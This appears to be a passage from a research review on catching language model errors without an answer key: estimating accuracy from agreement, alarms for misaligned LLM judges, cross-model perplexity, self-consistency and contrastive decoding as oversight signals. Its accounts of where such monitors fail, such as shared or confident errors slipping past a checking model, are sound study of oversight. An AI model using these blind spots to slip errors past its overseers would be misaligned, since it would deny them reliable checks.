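These calculations all assume that the models' accuracies are known. An operator with no answer key sees only how often the models agree, and many different situations can produce the same agreement rate. For example, the first pair of models agrees on 68% of questions, and so do two models that are each 80% accurate with independent errors. But a flag would have a precision of 10.9% with the first pair and 50% with the second.

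Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, wrote down the general relation for two-answer questions. If e₁₂ is the share of questions that both models get wrong, the agreement rate is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

With two models this is one equation in three unknowns. A third model makes the problem solvable if errors are independent, since e₁₂ is then e₁ × e₂ and the equation becomes

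2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Each pair of models supplies one such equation, and together they give

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If a third model with 80% accuracy is added to the original pair, the agreement rates are 0.68, 0.77 and 0.62, so the right-hand side is 0.36 × 0.54 / 0.24 = 0.81. Its square root is 0.9, so e₁ is 0.05. This is the correct error rate, found without checking whether any answer was right.

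The square root could also be −0.9, which would make the answering model wrong 95% of the time. Three models that are nearly always right agree exactly as often as three that are wrong at those same rates, so choosing the positive root requires assuming that at least most of the models do better than chance.

Shared errors make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous direction. If the answering and checking models share 25 of the 50 errors, and the third model's errors stay independent of theirs, the formula gives an error rate of 2.6% for the answering model, about half the true rate. If they share 40, it gives −0.9%. An operator can tell from a negative error rate that the independence assumption is wrong, but 2.6% looks plausible.

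Platanios, Blum and Mitchell used agreement between classifiers to estimate their error rates in NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "beverage". With three classifiers, and assuming their errors were independent, the estimates missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. They then dropped the assumption, added a fourth classifier and looked for the error rates that fit the observed agreement while keeping errors as close to independent as possible. This reduced the average miss to 0.5 points. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the same method missed by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 with eight.

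The method did much worse on harder collections of NELL data. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, found that it was off by 26 and 35 points on two of them. They reduced these errors to 15 and 18 points by adding logical rules, for example that nothing is both a city and an animal. If a classifier or group of classifiers breaks such a rule, at least one answer must be wrong, even if no two models disagree about the same question.

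Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, objects to the three-model formula. Suppose the true answer is yes for half the items and no for the rest, and two classifiers are each right on 90% of the yes items and 60% of the no items. Each has an error rate of 25%. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 8.5% of items, but multiplying the overall rates gives 6.25%. The formula's algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent across all items, which is usually false when accuracy differs between labels. Corrada-Emmanuel solves for accuracy on each label separately, using the counts of all eight ways three classifiers can vote. An impossible result shows that the errors are correlated, though correlated errors can also give plausible results. Treating the majority vote as the truth gives no such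 warning, because the resulting accuracies always look plausible.

With language models, this kind of estimate has proved better at ranking the models than at estimating how many errors they make. Rozza and colleagues gave nine models 1,560 questions, most of them multiple choice. Their program starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses those guesses to work out which answer to each question is probably right. It then rescores each model by how often it gave those answers, and repeats the two steps until the scores settle. It skips questions on which all the models agree, because unanimous answers give no information about which models are more reliable.

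Weighting the models by these scores produced 76.9% correct answers, compared with 63.0% for majority voting and 75.0% for the best single model. The same weighting method with access to the correct answers got 76.2%, which is too close to 76.9% to count as a difference. But the program's average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%. The program assumes that the models make errors independently, and they agreed on wrong answers more often than that assumption allows, so it counted shared errors as strong evidence that an answer was correct. An operator who trusted that confidence would expect about 14 errors in 1,560 answers, when there were about 360.

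### Alarms without an answer key

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. If they disagree on 32% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 32%, so at least one model must have an error rate of 16% or more. Agreement sets no such limit, because two models that agree on every question could both be right every time or wrong every time.

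*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this asymmetry into a test for models that grade other models' work. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every grade. A program then checks every possible combination of counts for the grades in the unknown answer key. The alarm goes off if no combination would let all the judges meet the minimum.

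Suppose two judges each mark the same 20 answers as pass or fail, and each must correctly identify at least half of the true passes and half of the true failures. The first judge fails only two answers, so it can meet this standard only if there are at most four true failures. The second passes only four, so it can meet the standard only if there are at most eight true passes. Together these limits allow for only 12 answers, not 20, so at least one judge falls short, but we can't tell which from the tallies alone.

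*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) demonstrates the test on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges say which of two chatbot answers is better or call a tie. The benchmark's authors preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's tallies were 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports that any standard above 46% sets off the alarm, but these tallies do not support that. If the correct tallies were 5, 15 and 5, the benchmark's authors could have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of those comparisons, and GPT-4 could have been right on 4, 15 and 3. Both would then score at least 60% on every grade, so a correct alarm set at 50% would not go off. The error in the example does not invalidate the test's logic, but judges would have to differ more than these two to trigger the alarm.

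A triggered alarm can also point to a fault in the questions. The alarm's logic depends on each comparison having one correct grade, but human experts agreed on only about 80% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel likens the alarm to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what caused a fire or how to put it out.

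## Confident errors and what a second model catches

The first premise is that the checking model tends to differ when an output is wrong. The best test of this premise is confident errors, which the answering model's own probabilities don't reveal. The strongest evidence comes from two 2026 papers. Gorbett and Jana measured the probability that a checking model assigns to the answering model's words. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues compared the meaning of answers from several models. Both groups also had to show that using a second model works better than asking the first one again.

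### Asking the same model again

Self-consistency is how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. One common measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing, using a small model that judges whether one sentence implies another. It then takes the entropy of the group sizes. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 3.3 bits.

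*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a confident error that gets past a self-consistency check. Asked ten times who originally sang "Fool If You Think It's Over", Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. The semantic entropy is only 0.47 bits, and two answers drawn at random with replacement from the ten differ 18% of the time. A weaker model, Mixtral-8x7B, named Chris Rea all ten times, so a Llama answer and a Mixtral answer differ 90% of the time.

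A better formula for self-consistency would not help much. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from all the pairwise comparisons among a model's ten answers. Its performance approximates the best any such formula could do, and existing formulas already came close to it. The network's AUROC rose when it also received comparisons with a second model's answers.

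More samples from the same model don't help much either. Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models on trivia questions. Twenty answers from the same model gave AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.84, while a single answer from each of the five gave 0.84 to 0.93.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine why a model's repeated samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they estimated how often a model picks each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes at those rates. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement among wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on graduate-level science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a stable preference for a particular wrong answer, which also affects every further sample. They also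 cite a finding by Tan and co-authors that such errors do not become rarer as models get larger.

### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

In Gorbett and Jana's method, the checking model doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the question followed by the answering model's answer, and computes the probability that it would have given each token of that answer. Cross-model perplexity, or CMP, combines these probabilities:

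CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(yₜ) is the checking model's probability for the token at position t, given the question and the answer up to that point. CMP is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, CMP is 1.4. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, CMP rises to 5.2.

Cross-model entropy, or CME, ignores which token the answering model chose. It measures how widely the checking model spreads its probability over all the tokens v that could come next, averaged over the positions in the answer:

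CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

A model might wrongly answer "1942" when asked what year America entered the Second World War. If the year is one token, a checking model that can answer correctly might give 97% to 1941, 2% to 1942 and 1% to another year, for a CMP of 50 and a CME of only 0.15. A checking model that can't answer might spread its probability evenly over 80 years, for a CMP of 80 and a CME of 4.4. CMP is high in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. CME can, but it is low in the case where the checking model could have corrected the mistake.

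Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They used up to 2,000 questions from each of four sets: MMLU, trivia questions with a supporting text, trivia questions without one, and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). The table gives mean AUROCs for the pairs in which the checking model's accuracy exceeded the answering model's by more than five percentage points.

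| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with text | Trivia without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the checking model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing the two models' final answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

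CMP did best on MMLU. Its mean AUROC across all 15 model pairs was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy, and it scored higher in 12 of the pairs. The largest gain was for OLMo-7B. That model's own entropy scored 0.50, which is chance, so it was as confident when wrong as when right. CMP scored 0.90 with Qwen2.5-7B as the checking model.

When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, the average CMP was about nine times higher on questions that only OLMo got wrong than on the rest, including those that both got wrong. OLMo's own entropy hardly varied. The first premise predicts this, but the averages overstate how well the signal works because a few very large perplexities can dominate them. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B on trivia with a supporting text, average CMP rose eighteenfold on the errors that only Llama made, but CMP's AUROC was only 0.77, compared with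 0.86 for Llama's own entropy.

On trivia questions without an accompanying text, the answering model's own entropy did slightly better on average than either CMP or CME. When a model can't recall a fact, its own probabilities often reflect that, so a second model adds less information.

Asking the checking model directly whether the answer was right barely beat chance on three of the four sets. It scored 0.60 on the fourth, arithmetic, but that result is doubtful because Gorbett and Jana report 0.46 from a separate run on eight of the same pairs.

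### Why comparing final answers works better on arithmetic

The best signal in three of the four columns is also the simplest: the checking model writes its own answer, and a program tests whether the two match. The score has a direct link to the condition for beating random review. For a flag that is either on or off,

AUROC = 1 − (s + f)/2

where s is the chance that the checking model repeats the same wrong answer, given that the answering model is wrong, and f is the chance that it differs, given that the answering model is right. An AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K means that s and f add up to about 0.2. On MMLU they add up to about 0.5. Two models that slip in an arithmetic problem can end up with almost any two numbers, whereas MMLU offers only three wrong options.

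CMP misses most of this advantage, possibly because the checking model reads the answering model's working before it reaches the final answer. Suppose the answering model adds 17 and 25, writes 52 instead of 42, and doubles it to get 104. By the time the checking model reaches "104", it has already read "52", so 104 is the natural next number. A checking model that works the problem out for itself never reads the mistake and gets 84. A less likely cause is that CMP averages over as many as 256 tokens, most of them harmless, so a single wrong step barely changes the score. When Gorbett and Jana computed CMP on the final number alone, for eight pairs, the mean AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

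The checking model needs only one pass to read an answer but a pass for every token to write one, so CMP uses much less compute than writing a second answer when answers are long. CMP works best on MMLU, but it saves the least compute there because each answer is a single letter. It saves the most on arithmetic, where comparing the models' final answers is far more accurate than CMP.

Gorbett and Jana also used CMP to decide which questions to pass to the stronger model. On MMLU, this recovered 80% of the difference in accuracy between the two models, averaged over every possible share of questions passed on. Using the answering model's own entropy recovered 55%, and choosing at random would recover 50%. On GSM8K, CMP recovered 63% and entropy recovered 58%.

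### Does the checking model need to be more capable?

Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU the second model doesn't need to be more capable than the first, provided its training was different. They base this on the correlation between the capability gap and CMP's AUROC, which was +0.12 on MMLU (p = 0.71), +0.63 on trivia questions with an accompanying text (p = 0.03) and −0.22 on GSM8K (p = 0.43). A larger gap clearly went with better detection only on the trivia questions. They also point out that the highest scores on MMLU came from models of about the same size.

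However, models of the same size can differ a lot in ability. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, while OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B each answered 56% correctly. The highest-scoring pair, OLMo checked by Qwen, had a gap of 15 points. OLMo was also the answering model in both of the two highest-scoring same-size pairs, so those scores may reflect how badly OLMo judges its own answers.

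The correlation also leaves out the two pairs most relevant to the claim. The value of +0.12 matches the correlation across the 13 pairs whose accuracy gap is more than five points. In the other two pairs, the models were almost equally accurate, and CMP's AUROC was only 0.58 in each. Including them raises the correlation to +0.32, though with 15 pairs that could still be chance. One of the two, Mistral checked by OLMo, is the only MMLU pair matched in both size and accuracy. In that pair, Mistral's own entropy did much better than CMP, with an AUROC of 0.72.

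The checking model's accuracy explains the MMLU results better than the accuracy gap between the two models does. CMP averaged 0.79 with Qwen2.5-7B as the checking model, 0.77 with Llama-3-8B, and 0.57 with the less accurate models. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model was 18 points more accurate than the tiny Gemma model it checked, but it got only 42% of the questions right, and CMP scored 0.57. Llama-3-8B was only five points more accurate than OLMo, and CMP scored 0.82. Gorbett and Jana are right that a large gap isn't necessary, but the checking model has to be good at the task.

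The figures give less support to the idea that different training is what matters. CMP scored 0.82 when Llama-3-8B checked the one-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.79 when Qwen2.5-7B did, although Qwen was the more accurate checker and came from another family. For the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, CMP also scored higher when the checker was a larger Qwen model (0.84) than when it was Llama (0.75).

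The trivia correlation is also questionable because the capability gaps on that set may partly measure brevity. Llama-3-8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without a supporting text but only 43% with one, worse than the one-billion-parameter Llama's 55%. The experiment stopped answers after eight tokens, so some of the errors may be long answers cut off before they gave the requested information.

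Every checking model in these experiments was at least as accurate as the answering model, so the experiments don't show how CMP performs with a weaker checker. The result for one closely matched pair is discouraging. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with an accompanying text, Qwen was one point more accurate than Mistral, but CMP scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85.

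### Comparing the meaning of several models' answers

Token probabilities penalise a right answer in unexpected words. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid some of this by comparing whole answers. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar two lists are. Let W be the average similarity between the answering model's own answers to a question, and C the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Then

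aleatoric term = 1 − W

epistemic term = W − C

total = 1 − C

The epistemic term is high when the answering model agrees with itself much more than with the others. The table gives some invented values.

| Answers | W | C | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats one answer and the others differ | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The model's own answers vary | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
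| The model repeats one answer and the others agree | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Self-consistency would flag only the middle row, while the total flags the first two rows equally. The last row could be a right answer or a shared error, and the three numbers would be the same in either case. W cancels out of the total, so the total simply measures disagreement between models.

The experiments used five models from different companies, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on ten tasks that included question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarising. To keep the comparison fair, both measures used ten answers, with two from each of the five models for the total and all ten from one model for self-consistency. The total had a higher mean AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on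 CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 0.13 on translation from German.

Some of these gains rest on very few errors. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, and on CoQA the models were right 93% to 97% of the time, so each model gave only three to seven wrong answers. The translation task had similarly few errors. The HotpotQA result, a rise in mean AUROC from 0.58 to 0.73, is much firmer because each model got between 29 and 42 questions wrong.

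On its own, the epistemic term beat self-consistency on only three or four of the ten tasks, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting sets of translation figures is right. It misses errors on questions where the model's answers vary, because W is then low, which keeps W − C small.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The total score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 means that a wrong answer gets a lower score than a right one about four times in ten.

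### Where disagreement works best

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the best models to compare are those that are good at the same things. For each task, they measured the redundancy of each pair of models, which is the number of questions both get right divided by the number at least one gets right, and averaged it over the pairs. If two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and 75 of those are the same questions, redundancy is 75/85, or 0.88. If only 62 are the same, it is 62/98, or 0.63.

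The epistemic term's AUROC rose with redundancy across the tasks (r = +0.72, p = 0.03). The signal works when models agree on right answers and give different wrong ones. When models succeed on different questions, a model that is wrong often disagrees with one that is right, so the signal flags many right answers and its precision falls. The signal did badly on summarising partly for this reason and partly because a text has many good summaries.

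High redundancy also goes with high accuracy, since models that get nearly everything right must get mostly the same things right. All five models scored above 90% on CoQA and on translation, two of the tasks where the signal did best. With about ten tasks, the correlation can't show whether redundancy or accuracy matters. The comparison also misses errors that models of similar size may share because they lack the same capacity. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) argues that disagreement among models from a fixed family does not reveal such errors.

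### When to consult the second model

Running a second model on every question costs money, so an operator may want to reserve it for some of them. Xue and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. Sample several answers from the answering model and measure how much they differ.
2. If they differ very little, accept the answer. If they differ a lot, flag it.
3. If they fall in between, sample answers from the checking model and flag the output when the two models' answers differ by more than a set amount.

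Hamidieh and colleagues object that consulting a second model only when the first looks uncertain misses the confident errors. They divided their pooled results into thirds by self-consistency and found that the epistemic term separated right from wrong answers best in the most consistent third. Even among the most consistent 5% of answers, the term was clearly higher for the wrong ones. On this view, an operator should consult the second model when the answering model looks most certain.

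The song example from Xue and colleagues' own paper illustrates the objection. Llama-3-70B's answers had an inconsistency score of only 0.18. If the lower cut-off were above 0.18, the rule would accept "Elkie Brooks" without querying Mixtral.

But part of Hamidieh and colleagues' result follows from their formula. Because the epistemic term is W − C, it can't become large when the model's own answers vary, whatever the other models answer. The term's weakness in the less consistent thirds therefore doesn't mean that a second model is useless there.

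The two groups also differ in how many calls to the second model it takes to catch an error. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are stable and 60 of those are wrong, while another 250 are mixed and 125 of those are wrong. Suppose the second model disagrees with 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Consulting it on the mixed answers takes 250 calls and catches 100 errors. Consulting it on the stable answers takes 600 calls and catches 48 errors, with 54 false alarms. An operator who is short of computing power should start with the mixed answers. An operator with enough to run the second model on everything should also check the stable answers, because no other signal would find those 48 errors.

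In practice, the rule saves less than it seems to. Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of questions. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUROC rose by at most 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Keeping 95% of that improvement required sending 72% to 86.5% of the questions to the second model, and keeping 70% required sending 39.5% to 48.5%. The middle range therefore has to be wide enough to include many answers that vary only a little.

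A rule that accepts stable answers without consulting a second model will miss many errors on hard questions, where stable answers are often wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those stable answers were wrong. These wrong answers made up about 70% of all its errors, so the rule would miss most of the model's errors.

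Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, with 48 questions and ten samples each. The model gave stable answers to 88% of the questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong, and they accounted for about three-quarters of all its errors. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its stable answers. Some GPQA questions may have a faulty answer key, which would make these error rates too high. Part of the stability comes from the order of the options, which an operator can check by shuffling them, without a second model. When Ding did this, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same answer, regardless of its position, on only 56% of questions.

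### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have tested either CMP or Hamidieh and colleagues' measure on the frontier models of late 2026. The most capable models in the two papers are GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both several generations old. Other work shows that newer models still make confident errors, but its findings are mixed on how much a second model would help.

*FirmCORe* (2026) tests models on judging how companies might work together. Qwen3.6-27B marked 90% of its answers to the Chinese version as high-confidence, and 32% of those were wrong. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 score well on a test of self-consistency but less well on tests of factual accuracy.

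A newer model's confidence can predict its errors much better than small models' confidence did on MMLU, where Gorbett and Jana measured an AUROC of 0.59. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5's stated confidence on 108 medical questions. GPT-5 got only about six of them wrong, so the figure is imprecise, and no AUROC could be calculated for GPT-5.5 because it made no errors. If 0.92 held on harder questions, a second model would have little room to improve on it. But Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs close to chance for the coding agents they tested, which suggests that such a high figure will not hold everywhere.

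A second model also misses some of the new confident errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4.7 on 46 of the science questions. Both were wrong on 12. They chose the same wrong option on six of those, so comparing their answers would have revealed only the other six.

Some commercial models no longer expose the probabilities that these methods need. In the tests reported in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate token at each position, which is too few to compute entropy. An operator can still measure CMP for such a model by using a checking model with public weights, because CMP requires only the answer's text and the checking model's probabilities. But models with public weights are usually less capable than the best closed models, and Gorbett and Jana's results don't cover checkers that are weaker than the model they check.

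Comparing two models' outputs does not require probabilities. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration task in which the testers had accepted an incorrect translation that caused no visible failure. They found the mistake when they tried a second model to save money and its output differed on that one unit.

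## What a stronger model adds to a weaker one, token by token

Cross-model perplexity penalises a token when the checking model gives it a low probability. Contrastive decoding, a text generation method, instead favours tokens to which a second, weaker model gives a low probability. Both methods compare two models' probabilities for the same token. An overseer who relies on such a comparison needs to know what it measures when one model is more capable than the other.

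### Contrastive decoding

A language model that always picks the most probable continuation tends to repeat itself, and one that draws tokens at random tends to wander off topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that small models have such faults more often than large ones. Their method subtracts the small model's preferences from the large model's. It scores each possible next token by

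score = log p(strong) − log p(weak)

and considers only tokens whose probability under the strong model is at least α times that of its most probable token. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1.

Suppose three of the candidates for the next token have these probabilities.

| Token | p(strong) | p(weak) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.79 |
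| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 |

C has by far the highest score, although the strong model gives it a probability of only 0.001. When both models give a token a tiny probability, the ratio can be huge even if the token makes no sense. The restriction removes C because 0.001 is less than 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06. The method then ranks B highest, because the strong model gives it half the probability of A while the weak model gives it very little.

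Li and colleagues give a real example in which the text had already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The strong model assigned much of its probability to repeating those words and only 0.1 to "1961", the correct continuation. The contrast strongly favours "1961". Without the restriction, though, the highest score would go to "NetMessage", a meaningless token to which the strong model assigned a probability of three in a billion and the weak model a far lower one.

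The restriction also protects easy tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero, lower than the scores of many bad continuations. But no other token can reach a tenth of that probability, so "orn" is the only candidate.

Human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the more probable tokens. Coherent text can still be false, so this is weak evidence about errors.

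### Better reasoning, worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried the method on questions with right answers. Their formula keeps more of the strong model's own preference:

score = (1 + β) log p(strong) − β log p(weak)

Here β sets how much the weak model counts. In the example, B still has a slightly higher weight than A when β = 0.5 (0.73 to 0.66), but A has the higher weight when β = 0.25.

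The strong model was Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, and the weak one was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The table gives accuracy with β = 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 77.5% | 77.1% |
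| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2% | 69.9% |

The arithmetic gain depended on the settings. Raising β to 1 lowered accuracy to 44.6%, and using a weak model with seven billion parameters also made results worse than ordinary decoding. There was no consistent gain when the strong model had to answer without writing out its working. O'Brien and Lewis suspect that the MATH problems are beyond the strong model, so the contrast has no skill to amplify.

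They also sorted the errors on 100 of the arithmetic problems by hand. With the contrast, missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while calculation errors rose from 4 to 8. Changes this small could be chance, though accuracy on standalone multiplication and subtraction also fell, from 58.4% to 57.6%. The contrast seems to help a model plan its reasoning, partly by making it copy less from the question, but it doesn't improve the model's arithmetic.

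Factual recall drops by about two points on each test. TriviaQA's answer key rejects many correct answers, but O'Brien and Lewis estimate that the loss would be much the same with a better key.

### An estimate of a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer an explanation for both the gains and the losses. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, called a logit. Suppose that each token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. Contrastive decoding then extends the line past the strong model and gives the logits of a larger model that nobody has built. With O'Brien and Lewis's formula, that model's size would be

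size(strong) × (size(strong) / size(weak))^β

For models with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and β = 0.5, this comes to about 430 billion parameters. On this account, the difference between the two models measures which tokens become more likely as models grow.

The straight line is a poor guide when a small model can already answer the question. Chang and colleagues describe a question whose clues point to bees. Both models produce that answer, but only the large one also treats "invertebrates" as possible. The probabilities follow the pattern of tokens A and B in the example, so contrastive decoding can prefer "invertebrates", a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly. This failure, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness", may explain part of the lost factual recall, since small models are also likely to recall famous facts. Their remedy adds models of intermediate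 size, which show that the probability of "bees" is still rising. It produced more factual text than contrastive decoding did.

The explanation also assumes that the two models learned from the same data. If a weak model trained on other text produces the name Biden much more often than the strong model does, the contrast pushes the output towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024. This makes disagreement harder to interpret for an overseer who has chosen a checking model from another company to avoid shared errors. Part of any difference between the two models will reflect their training data, and the probabilities alone don't show which part.

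### Doubts about the gains

Some of the gains that researchers later credited to contrastive decoding have other causes. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examines versions meant to stop image-reading models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. They contrast a model with a handicapped copy of itself, such as one given a distorted image. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the contrast mostly shifted answers towards "yes", which helped models that had been answering "no" too often. When the models drew tokens at random, the rule that discards improbable tokens left so few candidates that the models in effect always took the most probable one, which also raised their scores. Adjustments that had nothing to do with hallucination worked about as well. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that the same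 rule had a similar effect on longer answers, even with the contrast switched off.

This objection doesn't undermine O'Brien and Lewis's arithmetic result, because their baseline already took the most probable token every time, and the restriction alone can't change that choice. They also sampled answers with the restriction but without the contrast, and found no benefit once they took a majority vote over many of them.

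A more serious limitation for oversight is that the method does little to correct confident errors. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the mistakes of models that answer questions about sound recordings. The contrast reliably corrected answers in which the model was guessing or wrongly denied that there was any audio. It was much worse at correcting faulty reasoning and confident false statements, and models that made mostly those errors gained little or got worse. The variant in *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies the contrast only at tokens where uncertainty is high, which saves computation but does not correct the confident errors.

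### Divergence as a sign of quality

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, used the contrast between the two models to train the strong one instead of steering it. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions at each token as the strong model worked through school arithmetic problems. The divergence was below 0.1 for 60% of tokens and above 0.4 for about 20%. It averaged 1.99 where the models' top choices differed and 0.166 where they matched. Wang and colleagues then trained the strong model to move further from the weak one at the tokens above 0.4.

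Contrasting a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters with a general model a third of its size raised its GSM8K score from 42.5% to 70.6% without an answer key. The gain disappeared when the "weak" model was 42 points better at the task. Contrast with a weaker model did not always help, either. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model's average over five tests fell from 63.9% to 60.9% when it was contrasted with a model 15 points behind it. Models already tuned to follow instructions barely changed.

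Wang and colleagues' results give only limited support to their view that high divergence marks the critical steps in reasoning. Average accuracy was 54.0% when they trained on tokens selected by divergence and 53.8% when they trained on all tokens, so selection mainly saved computation. They also warn that divergence can be large when both models are following a wrong line of reasoning. To reduce this risk, they used problems that the strong model could mostly solve and trained only on the first 128 tokens of each solution.

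Contrastive decoding and this training method favour tokens that diverge from the weaker model's predictions, whereas an error flag treats divergence from the checking model as a sign of a mistake. If the weak model in the earlier example were the checking model, its perplexity would be 2 for token A and 20 for token B, so a flag would send B to review even though contrastive decoding prefers it. The right interpretation depends on which model has learned more. A strong checking model may assign a token low probability because the token is wrong, while a weak one may do so because it has never learned the fact.

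Sometimes the difference in logits reflects an instruction rather than knowledge. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) ran one small model twice on the reasoning that a large model was writing, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. They then added five times the difference in logits to the large model's own. Steering Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with a 0.6-billion-parameter model shortened its reasoning by 31% over 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 70.8%, which Luo and Chen treat as no change. In correct solutions, between 65% and 89% of the removed text came after the right answer first appeared. A small model can recognise words that open another round of checking even on a problem it couldn't solve.

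### What a small model could have known

An overseer who reviews every token on which a model is uncertain will spend much of their time on tokens where several continuations are fine. A stronger model can help filter these out. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) compares the prompts "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". A small model may be unsure how to continue either, but only the first has a single right continuation.

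Nobody has the true probabilities for ordinary text, so a large model stands in for them. The experiment had five steps:

1. Run a small model over a text and pick out tokens where its entropy is in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits.
2. Run a large model over the same text.
3. If the large model's entropy is close to zero, label the small model's uncertainty epistemic.
4. If the large model's entropy is in the same band as the small model's, label the uncertainty aleatoric.
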